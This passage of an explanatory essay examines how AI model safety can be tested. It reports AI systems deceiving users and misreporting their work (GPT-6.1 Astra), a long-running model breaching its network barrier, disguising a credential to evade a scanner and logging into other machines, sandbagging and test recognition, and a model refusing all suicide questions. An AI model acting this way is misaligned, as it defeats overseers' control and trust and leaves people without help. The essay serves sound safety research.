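The formula assumes that testers draw their inputs from the same mix that the system will meet in use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two mixes must be identical, not just similar. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its critical job. The manufacturer's operating records wouldn't include that mode, because nobody regards maintenance as normal operation. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sent that combination, the software would occasionally fail, even if every other input matched the records.

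The pharmacy has a milder version of this problem. Only one prescription in 500 is for a weekly drug, so a test of 3,000 ordinary drafts would include about six of them. Six correct answers can't rule out that the model gets 39 per cent of weekly prescriptions wrong (by the exact formula, since 3/*n* is too rough for such a small number). The overall limit of one in 1,000 would still be correct for this pharmacy, but not for an arthritis clinic, where weekly drugs are more common. Testers can solve this by testing weekly prescriptions separately, and 3,000 correct drafts would support a limit of one in 1,000 for that kind. But they can do this only for kinds of input they have thought to separate.

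For a public chatbot, the best source of realistic inputs is a record of what people typed to the previous model. But people ask a better model to do different things, and in a long conversation their messages depend on the model's replies. Developers can also have another model write test conversations. But if that model produces three million conversations by rewording 3,000 basic requests, the number of independent trials may be closer to 3,000. The developer also has to hope that the model being tested behaves the same way in a test as in use, even if it can tell the difference.

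The same difficulty arose with the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. Engineers tested it intensively, but according to Littlewood the tests were not statistically representative of real emergencies, so nobody could calculate a failure rate from them. Experts had to weigh the tests informally alongside other evidence. They agreed that the evidence as a whole supported a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, not the one in 10,000 first required.

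### Judging the answers

A clean run means little if nobody would have noticed a failure, and Ladkin and Littlewood list perfect detection among their conditions. If the judge catches a fraction *s* of the failures, a clean run of *n* trials limits the rate of *caught* failures to 3/*n* and the rate of all failures to 3/(*ns*). A judge that catches four in five failures raises the limit by only a quarter. With one that catches one in five, three million clean conversations support a limit of five in a million, or 5,000 failures a day for the chatbot.

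Having people read three million conversations would cost too much, since at two minutes each it would take fifty people a year. Ashmore's tests could use an exact specification of the correct answer, but even so, the software could run about a million tests a second without checking the answers and only 320 with checking. No such specification exists for a conversation, so developers often use another language model as the judge and have people read whatever it flags. If the judge wrongly flags one conversation in 1,000, people have 3,000 to read, which would take about a hundred hours.

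Missed failures are the more serious problem. The developer can estimate *s* by planting known failures, as the hospital could do with its pharmacist, but these are probably easier to recognise than the rest. If the judge was trained on much the same text as the model, it may also make the same mistakes. A judge that rates "once a day" as likely wording, as the model does, might pass every wrong methotrexate label, making *s* close to zero for the error that matters most. Other failures don't show in the text. A tester who reads sensible general advice on stopping a medicine can't know that the patient has been on steroids for years.

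### Users who look for failures

Some users of a public chatbot look for its weak points because they want it to do something its developer forbids, whereas no one directs ice at the pitot tube with the weakest heater.

Even blind attempts can succeed if an attacker makes enough of them. If one conversation in a million produces the forbidden result, then by the same 3/*n* formula that testers use, someone who runs three million such conversations has a 95 per cent chance of getting that result at least once. Most attackers do better because they learn from each attempt. Once they find a wording that works, they can reuse it and post it online for others. A failure that occurs once in 10 billion ordinary conversations might then happen thousands of times a day.

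So the failure rate for these users is not fixed, and testing on ordinary inputs cannot put an upper limit on it. Ladkin and Littlewood mention the same danger in their maintenance-mode example, where an insider who knew the right combination could make the software fail almost continually. If skilled people hired to attack the model before release find nothing in 1,000 hours, that is some evidence of how much effort an attack takes, but only for people with similar skill, tools and time. A million members of the public will put in far more hours than any hired team.

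This matters less to the hospital, where doctors write the prescriptions and have no wish to confuse the model. The developer of a public chatbot can reduce the problem by limiting attempts and closing accounts, but these measures change how people use the model without lowering its own failure rate.

### A model that changes

The bound applies to the exact system that was tested. After a fix, Littlewood recommends treating the program as new and counting only the failure-free running since then, because a fix can introduce a new error and nothing in the program's earlier record limits how bad that error might be. Caution is even more warranted when a neural network is fixed by retraining, because nobody can trace what else the retraining has changed.

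A developer who finds one failure in three million conversations and retrains the model must therefore run all three million again, preferably with new conversations. Repeating this until a version passes makes it more likely that an unsafe model will pass by chance. A model that fails on average once in a million conversations has a 5 per cent chance of getting through three million without a failure. If a developer tests twenty versions with that failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The developer should therefore report every version tested, including those that failed.

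The rest of the system may also change while the weights stay the same. The developer might rewrite the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, or connect the model to a new database. A model that keeps notes about a user from earlier conversations no longer starts each conversation in the same state, which breaks another of Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions. Each test of such a model should cover a user's whole history, and three million histories would cost far more to run than three million short conversations.

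### Driverless cars

Regulators and the public already accept some products largely because they have performed well in trials and early use. Of these, driverless cars are the most like language models, since they also depend on neural networks.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the bound to driverless cars when they were still experimental. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If the cars caused deaths at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show safety in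 this way before release and would need other methods.

Waymo, the largest American operator, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost the smaller of those distances, 275 million. But the company says it still hasn't driven enough to show a difference in deaths. The 275 million figure assumes that nobody dies, and Waymo counts every crash its cars are involved in, regardless of fault.

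Testing for more common kinds of crash takes fewer miles. American drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 4 million miles without an injury would have been enough to show that self-driving cars matched that rate. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had on the same streets, or about 3 instead of 58. Its latest peer-reviewed results cover a shorter distance, 56.7 million miles. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

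These are Waymo's own studies, but an independent one also found fewer crashes. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study by IIHS, a US road-safety institute, of about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in crashes ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers.

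The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that the cars stayed off motorways during the study, and that they often drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which airbags inflated fell by 82 per cent. A good average can also hide particular faults. CBT News, a trade publication, mentions several recalls and federal scrutiny of specific incidents.

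Overall, there is strong evidence that these cars crash less than human drivers do on the streets where they operate. But most of it came after release, as Kalra and Paddock expected. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and added other cities one at a time. The totals also combine many versions of the software. To decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, the company relies on a safety case, with evidence from simulations and other tests. In one simulation, Waymo recreated fatal crashes from an Arizona suburb. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

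A hospital could copy much of this. It could introduce the model on one ward, compare its error rate with that of pharmacists working alone, and count the drafts that pharmacists correct as well as the rare errors that reach patients. A public chatbot is harder to assess this way. A crash is easy to recognise and American operators have to report it, but a developer may see no trace of a harmful conversation. There is also no human average to compare with for some of what a chatbot does. Rare failures may have different causes from common ones, so a chatbot that seldom makes mistakes about drug doses might still be easy to talk into helping a poisoner.

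### Medicines

Regulators approve medicines without a full account of how they work. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, though researchers still disagree about why it helps. Medicines are therefore an encouraging example for developers who can't explain their models.

Drug companies usually test a new medicine on people in three phases. They first give it to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose, then to perhaps a few hundred patients, and finally to hundreds or thousands. In the large trials, chance normally decides who gets the new drug and who gets a placebo or an existing treatment. The comparison is essential because patients fall ill for many reasons. If 20 of 1,000 patients on a new painkiller have heart attacks, nobody can tell whether the drug is responsible without knowing how many would have had one anyway. The 3/*n* bound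 is useful only for harms so unusual that a single case would point to the drug.

The trials are too small to rule out those harms. For drugs taken long-term for conditions that aren't life-threatening, international guidelines suggest giving the drug to about 1,500 people before approval, including at least 100 who take it for a year. If none of the 1,500 has a certain reaction, its rate is probably below one in 500. If a million patients then took the drug, 2,000 of them could still have the reaction.

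Regulators therefore want other evidence too. Companies test the drug on animals, usually of two species, at doses well above those for people. They study how the body absorbs the drug, breaks it down and gets rid of it, and which other drugs interfere with this. They must also show that the factory makes every batch to the same standard. Much of this work involves analyzing causes. For example, a chemist who knows that the same liver enzyme breaks down two drugs can predict that they may be dangerous together before any patient has taken both.

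Even so, many problems appear only after approval. Nicholas Downing and colleagues reported in 2017 on 222 new drugs that the US regulator had approved from 2001 to 2010. For 71 of them, or 32 per cent, the regulator later issued a serious new warning or safety notice, or the drug came off the market for safety reasons. Only three were withdrawn. The first problem typically emerged about four years after approval. The maker of the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, withdrew it in 2004 after five years on the market, when a long trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

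Developers of AI models could adopt several of these practices. Random comparison is easier with software than with drugs. A hospital group could choose at random which of its pharmacies use the model, then compare how many patients come to harm. Approval for a stated use, compulsory reports of harm and a regulator's power to withdraw the product would also make sense for AI. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it from everyone in minutes, unless it has let people download the weights.

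But a medicine keeps the same chemical structure for as long as it is on sale, so evidence from its first patients still applies years later. Developers may replace a model after a few months, which is less time than regulators typically needed to find the first problem with a drug. Model failures can also spread in a way that side effects can't, because a sentence that defeats one copy of a model will probably defeat every other copy, and people can share it online.

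## What do tests of language models find, and what do they miss?

Developers usually test a language model for particular dangers, using a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, or simulated agent tasks. They seldom sample millions of ordinary conversations. These targeted tests have found faults serious enough to stop a release. They have also missed faults that appeared only when people gave a model longer tasks, and their results can be misleading if a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

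In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests reading safety tests as a biologist reads experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurements support. The answers differ for the three main kinds of test.

| Kind of test | What testers measure | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Whether the model can do a harmful task, or help someone do it | The model could not cause this harm even if someone wanted it to |
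| Resistance to misuse | How often people who seek forbidden help get it | People with similar skill and time will seldom succeed |
| Conduct as an agent | What the model does when it has tools and a job | The model will act similarly in similar jobs |

Developers publish test results in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, covers the model's capabilities, its safeguards against misuse and its safety as an agent.

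### What a model can do

In January 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described the argument AI companies had relied on for a couple of years, that a model that can't do dangerous things must be safe to release. The argument is strong where it applies because it doesn't depend on how the model tends to behave. For example, nobody can get a model to design a weapon if it lacks the ability.

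The argument that low test scores show a model is safe weakens as models improve. Researchers released a set of biology tests called LAB-Bench in July 2024. By September, an OpenAI model had scored 75 per cent on its questions about fixing errors in laboratory instructions, while human experts with internet access scored about 79 per cent. A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, but the developer then needs another reason to call it safe.

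Many capability tests are quizzes that a computer can mark. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that quizzes made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's published tests for biological risk, half of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Quizzes are easy to repeat and compare, but it is uncertain what their results imply about anyone's ability to make a weapon.

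Companies therefore also give experts a hard task and let them use the model. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from one such exercise in the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no team's plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its next threshold for biological risk. The blogger agrees but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have crossed that threshold.

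### Why a capability score is a lower bound

A capability test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because a model that fails a task may still be capable of it. The testers might have worded the request badly, left out a useful tool or stopped too early.

The number of attempts a test allows can greatly change a model's score. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research tasks, allowing the model one attempt at each. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, the company later recalculated the same model's score with several attempts and got about 0.72. Allowing several attempts is realistic when a user can easily pick out the best result. If a model succeeded on 15 per cent of attempts and the attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once in eight attempts 73 per cent of the time.

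Elicitation is testers' term for the effort to bring out a model's full ability. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list assumptions behind any claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, including that elicitation was adequate, that the list of threats is complete, and that the test tasks are good stand-ins for the real ones. They argue that regulators should make developers state and justify these assumptions, many of which nobody can currently justify well.

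The stand-ins matter because a score is a lower bound on a model's ability only for the tasks in the test. A model that passes a biology quiz may still be useless in a laboratory. It may also have seen the questions during training, in which case the score overstates its knowledge. Testing models one at a time can also underestimate danger. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) points out that an attacker could combine several models that each seem safe alone.

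### What people can get a model to do

Once a model can help with something dangerous, the developer has to show that users will not get that help from it. Testers send it harmful requests and measure how often it complies. They also hire people to look for ways around its safeguards, which is called red-teaming.

The simplest measure is how often the model refuses, but it can reward the wrong behaviour. In a paper dated 13 November 2026, Anthropic gave the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that such a model could score well while leaving a person in crisis without support. Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. A hospital would need both figures, because a model that refused every question about doses would never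 state a wrong dose but would not help staff who needed the right one.

Tests with one message per conversation miss people who work up to a harmful request gradually. Business Standard describes an example from Anthropic's paper in which a user presents a romance scam as help for a recently widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question might look innocent, but together they show that the user is choosing a victim. Anthropic has another model play the user and respond to what the tested model writes. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

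Whether a test uses one message or several affects which model looks safest. Cisco, which sells security products for AI, tried to get forbidden answers from various models. Depending on the model, it succeeded 2 to 65 per cent of the time with one message and 8 to 88 per cent with several. The models also came out in a different order, so a customer who compared only the single-message results might choose the wrong one.

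Scores also depend on small choices by the testers, such as whether questions are multiple-choice and how the options are ordered. If another language model marks the answers, it may favour longer ones or ones from models by the same company. It may also pass a response that gives harmful information because the response includes a warning. Anthropic recommends checking such judges against human experts, and its *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges how much depends on these details. In that paper, "safer than its predecessor" means only that a model scored better on tests that someone built.

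Developers can also use more skilled attackers in a test. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that attacks the company's filters against biological-weapons requests. Anthropic wanted the system to find at least as much as hundreds of outsiders had when it paid them for successful attacks, and it considers that goal met as of October 2026. If the system found no way past the filters, that would be better evidence of their strength than if a small team found none, though not evidence that they would withstand a state with more resources than either.

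### Stopping GPT-6.1 Astra

An agent can do harm without being asked to, so testers also examine how it behaves during ordinary work. Anthropic's researchers imagine situations in which a failure would matter, write them up as simulated workplaces and run models in them. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from UK AISI, a British government institute, describes simulations of models doing safety research inside an AI company.

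In September 2026, tests of conduct led OpenAI to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI said on 28 September that internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and more prone to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It sometimes gave users an inaccurate account of what it had and had not done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes used outside tools and services even when that could be unsafe.

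The same model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. In a statement quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and having it keep working when it meets an obstacle. A developer that had tested only whether the model finished its tasks would have recorded an improvement.

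This was a favourable case for testing because OpenAI had the previous model to compare with and needed only to find a problem, not to show that none existed. Even so, the tests did not show why Astra got worse, and OpenAI still has to investigate that before it knows what to change.

### A model that kept trying

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described an internal model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. While a limited group of staff used the model under monitoring, it showed faults that none of the company's pre-release tests had covered.

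In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only on Slack, OpenAI's messaging service, but the contest's rules required entrants to submit them on GitHub. The model followed the contest's rules. OpenAI had blocked its access to the outside world, so it spent an hour looking for a weakness in the barrier, found one and published its work. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

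In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised a credential so that the scanner would not recognise it. It said, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get round the scanner. Each step could look acceptable to a monitor that checked one action at a time.

Shorter tests missed this because testers can't learn what a model would do after an hour of trying if it stops at the first obstacle. Greater persistence created a way of failing that earlier models hardly had, so their good records were poor evidence about this model. Downer calls this the problem of relevance.

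OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows each task from start to finish and can stop it. It then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model logged into other running machines without good reason after a resource it was using disappeared. OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported that the model had not seriously evaded the safeguards again.

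That is encouraging, but the evidence is OpenAI's own, and the replay was small. Turning failures into tests also has a general problem. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, noticed that Anthropic seemed to run the same tests on many versions of a model during training and use the results to guide the training. If a company keeps training a model until it passes, every model it releases will have passed, whether training removed the underlying fault or only stopped it from showing up in those tests.

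OpenAI has a partial answer, since it found that improvements on the incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in real use. A developer can get stronger evidence by keeping some tests out of training. But the test writers still have to think of the situations, and nobody at OpenAI had thought of this one.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Tests miss some failures only because those failures are rare. A test set typically has hundreds or thousands of prompts, while a popular model may receive billions a day. By the 3/*n* bound, 900 prompts without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below one in 300, so the next 90,000 prompts could produce anywhere from no failures to about 300.

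Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each prompt. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. The paper calls the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. Two prompts might both look safe after one try, even if the probability of a harmful answer is one in 10,000 for the first and one in a billion for the second.

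Most of the risk comes from the few worst prompts, and a larger sample will usually contain worse ones. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to follow a simple law when *n* is large:

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

*C* and *k* are constants that researchers estimate from the ten worst prompts in the test. The law comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records.

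Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. Then −ln *Q* falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third, when *n* increases tenfold. If it continues to fall by a third each time, these are the forecasts:

| Number of prompts | Forecast for the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | Harmful answer once in 1,000,000 tries |
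| 1,000 | Once in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | Once in about 460 |
| 100,000 | Once in about 60 |

A developer who saw no harmful answers among 1,000 prompts could therefore learn that trouble was likely at 100,000, and fix it before release.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tried the prompts on two Claude models and on versions of those models that had been through only the first stage of training. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the results from samples of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time. Forecasts of misuse across 90,000 prompts, made from 900, were that close 86 per cent of the time. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent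 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ones.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, but much better than no estimate. In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one harmful sentence or keyword, which is quick to compute but only approximates how likely the model is to give an attacker useful help. A forecast also depends on which prompts happen to be sampled, because it uses only ten.

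Like the 3/*n* bound, the method assumes that the test prompts come from the same mix as the prompts the model receives in use. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and limit their misuse forecasts to attackers who don't adapt to the model's replies. If an attacker finds a kind of prompt that the sample didn't include, the trend among the sampled prompts gives no information about it. The assumption also fails if the model can tell the two mixes apart and acts differently in each.

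### Models that recognise tests

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. The model might notice that a company's name sounds invented, that a file is suspiciously convenient, or that an obstacle seems to be there to tempt it.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would give the test the higher rating about 83 per cent of the time. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, and the humans in the study scored 92.

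Testers can also count how often a model says, unprompted, that it may be being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13 per cent of the conversations that an automated tester held with it before its release in September 2025. Such counts are another lower bound on how often models recognise tests, because a model may recognise one without saying so. Anthropic accepted in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than a hundred experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected.

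After its model Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions in a cybersecurity incident, Anthropic built a simulation of the incident and ran two newer models in it. Anthropic found that the newer models took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, though still at worrying rates. But every time they did, they had first stated, correctly, that the setting was simulated. These results therefore don't show whether the models would have done the same on a real network, where they might have held back or might have mistaken the network for a simulation too.

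### Switching the recognition off

A model that mentions being tested and then behaves well might have behaved well anyway. To find out whether recognising the test changes its behaviour, researchers try to suppress that recognition and run the same test again.

Researchers can change how strongly a model treats a situation as a test, usually with a technique called activation steering. As a network processes text, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers record these for prompts from tests and for ordinary prompts, then subtract the ordinary average from the test average. The result is a direction, *c*, that stands for "this is a test". While the model runs, they add α*c* to its activations, which pushes it towards treating the situation as a test if α is positive and away from doing so if α is negative.

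In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua and colleagues checked the technique on a model they had trained to add a harmless kind of note to its code more often in tests than in real use, and to take a certain cue as a sign of a test. When they steered it away from the "test" direction, it behaved as if in real use even when the cue was present. They had found the direction before this training, which matters because a developer wouldn't know in advance what its own model had learned to hide. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) extends this work to six models with openly available weights.

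Anthropic applied steering to Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it, and harmful behaviour increased in some tests. This suggests that recognising tests had made the model look somewhat better than it was. But steering may also make a model behave worse simply by disturbing it. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) omits results for some settings in one steering experiment because they made the model write invalid code in more than a tenth of the examples. A careful comparison should also include steering of equal strength in random directions, to show how much of the change comes from the disturbance itself.

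The same paper examines why models behave differently in tests. The researchers steered a model towards features linked with scheming and, separately, towards features linked with sycophancy, the tendency to give people what they seem to want. Both kinds of steering increased the model's evaluation awareness by about the same amount. Training models to be more sycophantic also made them better at noticing signs of a test. So a model might behave well in a test because it has learned to match the testers' expectations, and not because it is hiding bad intentions, as people often assume. The test result would be misleading either way, but the remedy might be different.

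### When recognition matters

A little algebra shows when recognition makes a test misleading. Suppose a model acts harmfully at rate *t* when it takes a situation for a test and at rate *u* when it takes it for real. It recognises a fraction *r* of tests, and it mistakes a fraction *m* of real situations for tests. If the tests and the real situations are otherwise alike, then

harm rate in tests = *rt* + (1 − *r*)*u*

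harm rate in use = *mt* + (1 − *m*)*u*

and the rate in use exceeds the rate in tests by

(*r* − *m*)(*u* − *t*)

Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of tests and mistakes 5 per cent of real jobs for tests. It does harm in 0.1 per cent of the situations it takes for tests and 2 per cent of those it takes for real. Testers would measure a harm rate of about 0.5 per cent, but the rate in use would be about 1.9 per cent. If the model recognised every test, testers would measure 0.1 per cent, and however many tests they ran, they would not learn how often it does harm in situations it takes for real.

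The difference is zero if either bracket is zero. Recognising a test therefore doesn't bias the result if it doesn't change the model's behaviour. A language model that misreads "QD" on a prescription will probably misread it in a test too, because it can't avoid an error it doesn't detect. The difference is also zero if the model can't tell tests from real use, as when a tester types exactly what an attacker would type.

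Capability tests are affected only if a model performs below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Business Standard, Anthropic's Risk Report says that a model might do this because someone told it to, or on its own to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Claude Opus 4.6 by having a model read 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The blogger objects that this method relies on the tested model admitting in writing what it is doing, which a more capable model might not do.

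The error can also go the other way, because *u* may be smaller than *t*. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is meant to measure. They respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. A developer could therefore use the scores to choose between two versions of a model, but not to state how often either would ignore a warning. Such scores would be enough for a decision like the one on GPT-6.1 Astra, which depended on a comparison with the previous model, but not for a claim that failures are rarer than one in a million.

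### Tests made from real work

The obvious remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. Anthropic now starts some test scenarios from transcripts of real work inside the company and runs them on realistic computer systems. OpenAI also studies how its models behave in training and in real use, where there is no artificial setting to notice. In the algebra above, these methods bring *r* closer to *m*.

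Each improvement may not last long. OpenAI notes that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistencies in invented data, so newer models may notice that an environment is artificial when older ones did not. Records of real work also come from older models, so OpenAI could not have used its records of short tasks to predict how its long-running model would behave after facing a barrier for an hour.

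A developer can avoid the difference between tests and use by giving the model real work with a small group, watching closely and stopping if something goes wrong. OpenAI found the long-running model's faults this way and now treats such trials as a necessary complement to testing before release. But the model's work reached a public website before anyone stopped it, and the first failure in another trial could be much worse.

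Most dangerous situations are also too rare to appear in a small trial. A developer can copy 1,000 ordinary programming sessions from its records, but the model may not come across a colleague's password in any of them. To test what it does with one, testers usually have to plant the password, and a capable model may notice that it was planted.

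## Can a developer check a model by studying its weights?

A developer who looks inside a model can sometimes work out why it gave a particular answer, and researchers have used such methods to find faults that their colleagues had planted. But nobody can yet use them to show that a model has no undiscovered harmful behaviour.

Explaining one fault in a model doesn't rule out others. Suppose the hospital's pharmacy model writes "once a day" for methotrexate, which arthritis patients take weekly. An engineer might find that the error comes from a part of the network that pushes the model towards "day" in every dosing instruction, and she could try to correct it. To promise the hospital that the error won't return, she would also have to know that nothing else in the network can cause it. For example, the model might also have learned to copy wording from the patient's previous prescription,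 which could be wrong too.

An engineer who finds ice in a pitot tube must also work out how it affects the display, but she has drawings of every part in between. No such drawings exist for a language model. Most methods also examine a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes from an input), so what researchers see depends on which inputs they try, as it does in testing.

### Probes

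The simplest tool is a probe, a small formula that detects one concept in the activations. To find out whether the pharmacy model registers that a drug is weekly, engineers could run it on 1,000 prescriptions, half of them weekly, and record the activations *h* at one layer of the network. They would then fit a list of numbers *w* and a constant *b* so that

*w* · *h* + *b*

is positive for weekly drugs and negative for the rest. Finally, they would check the formula on drugs that they had left out of the fitting.

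If the probe works, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, makes this criticism of probes. The activations might encode that methotrexate is taken weekly, yet the model might still write "once a day" because the part that words the instruction doesn't use that information. Engineers can check for this by steering the model along the direction *w* and seeing whether the wording changes.

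A probe also finds only what someone thought to look for. One trained on drugs taken weekly would not help engineers discover that the model gives dangerous advice about stopping steroids.

### Sparse dictionaries

To find concepts that nobody has listed in advance, researchers need a way to divide activations into meaningful parts. Single neurons, the network's computing units, rarely work as those parts. Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that most neurons in language models respond to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. The explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each concept.

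A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to recover those combinations. It learns a dictionary of directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

The numbers *f* are zero or positive and say how active each feature is. If *ĥ* is the rebuilt activation, training makes this total as small as possible:

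‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalises using many features at once. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Researchers, or another language model, then read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and label it. One of Amodei's examples is a feature for "genres of music that express discontent". Researchers can also strengthen a feature. When Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

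Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its mid-sized models, but Amodei believes that even a small model may have a billion or more concepts. If he is right, the dictionary covered about 3 per cent of them at most. The difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one, *h* − *ĥ*, may also contain something important that has no label. So a developer who finds no feature for deception cannot conclude that the model has no mechanism for it.

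Researchers have become less enthusiastic about these dictionaries. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, discusses findings that cast doubt on their practical value (Nanda (2025), in *[Fireside Chat] White-box Methods for AI Control*). He also discusses the field's shift from seeking perfect understanding to solving particular problems.

### Tracing a single answer

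An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps by which a model gets from one prompt to one response, as Willison explains in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, quoting Anthropic's definition. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers trace the answer roughly as follows:

1. They run the model on the question and list the dictionary features that become active, such as "Dallas", "capital" and "Texas".
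2. They estimate how much each feature raised or lowered the later ones and the final answer. For this they treat the network as linear near this particular input, so that a feature's contribution is its activity multiplied by a slope.
3. They drop the weak links. In the remaining diagram, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin".
4. They test the diagram by changing a feature in the running model. If "Texas" is a real step, replacing it with another state should change the answer to that state's capital.

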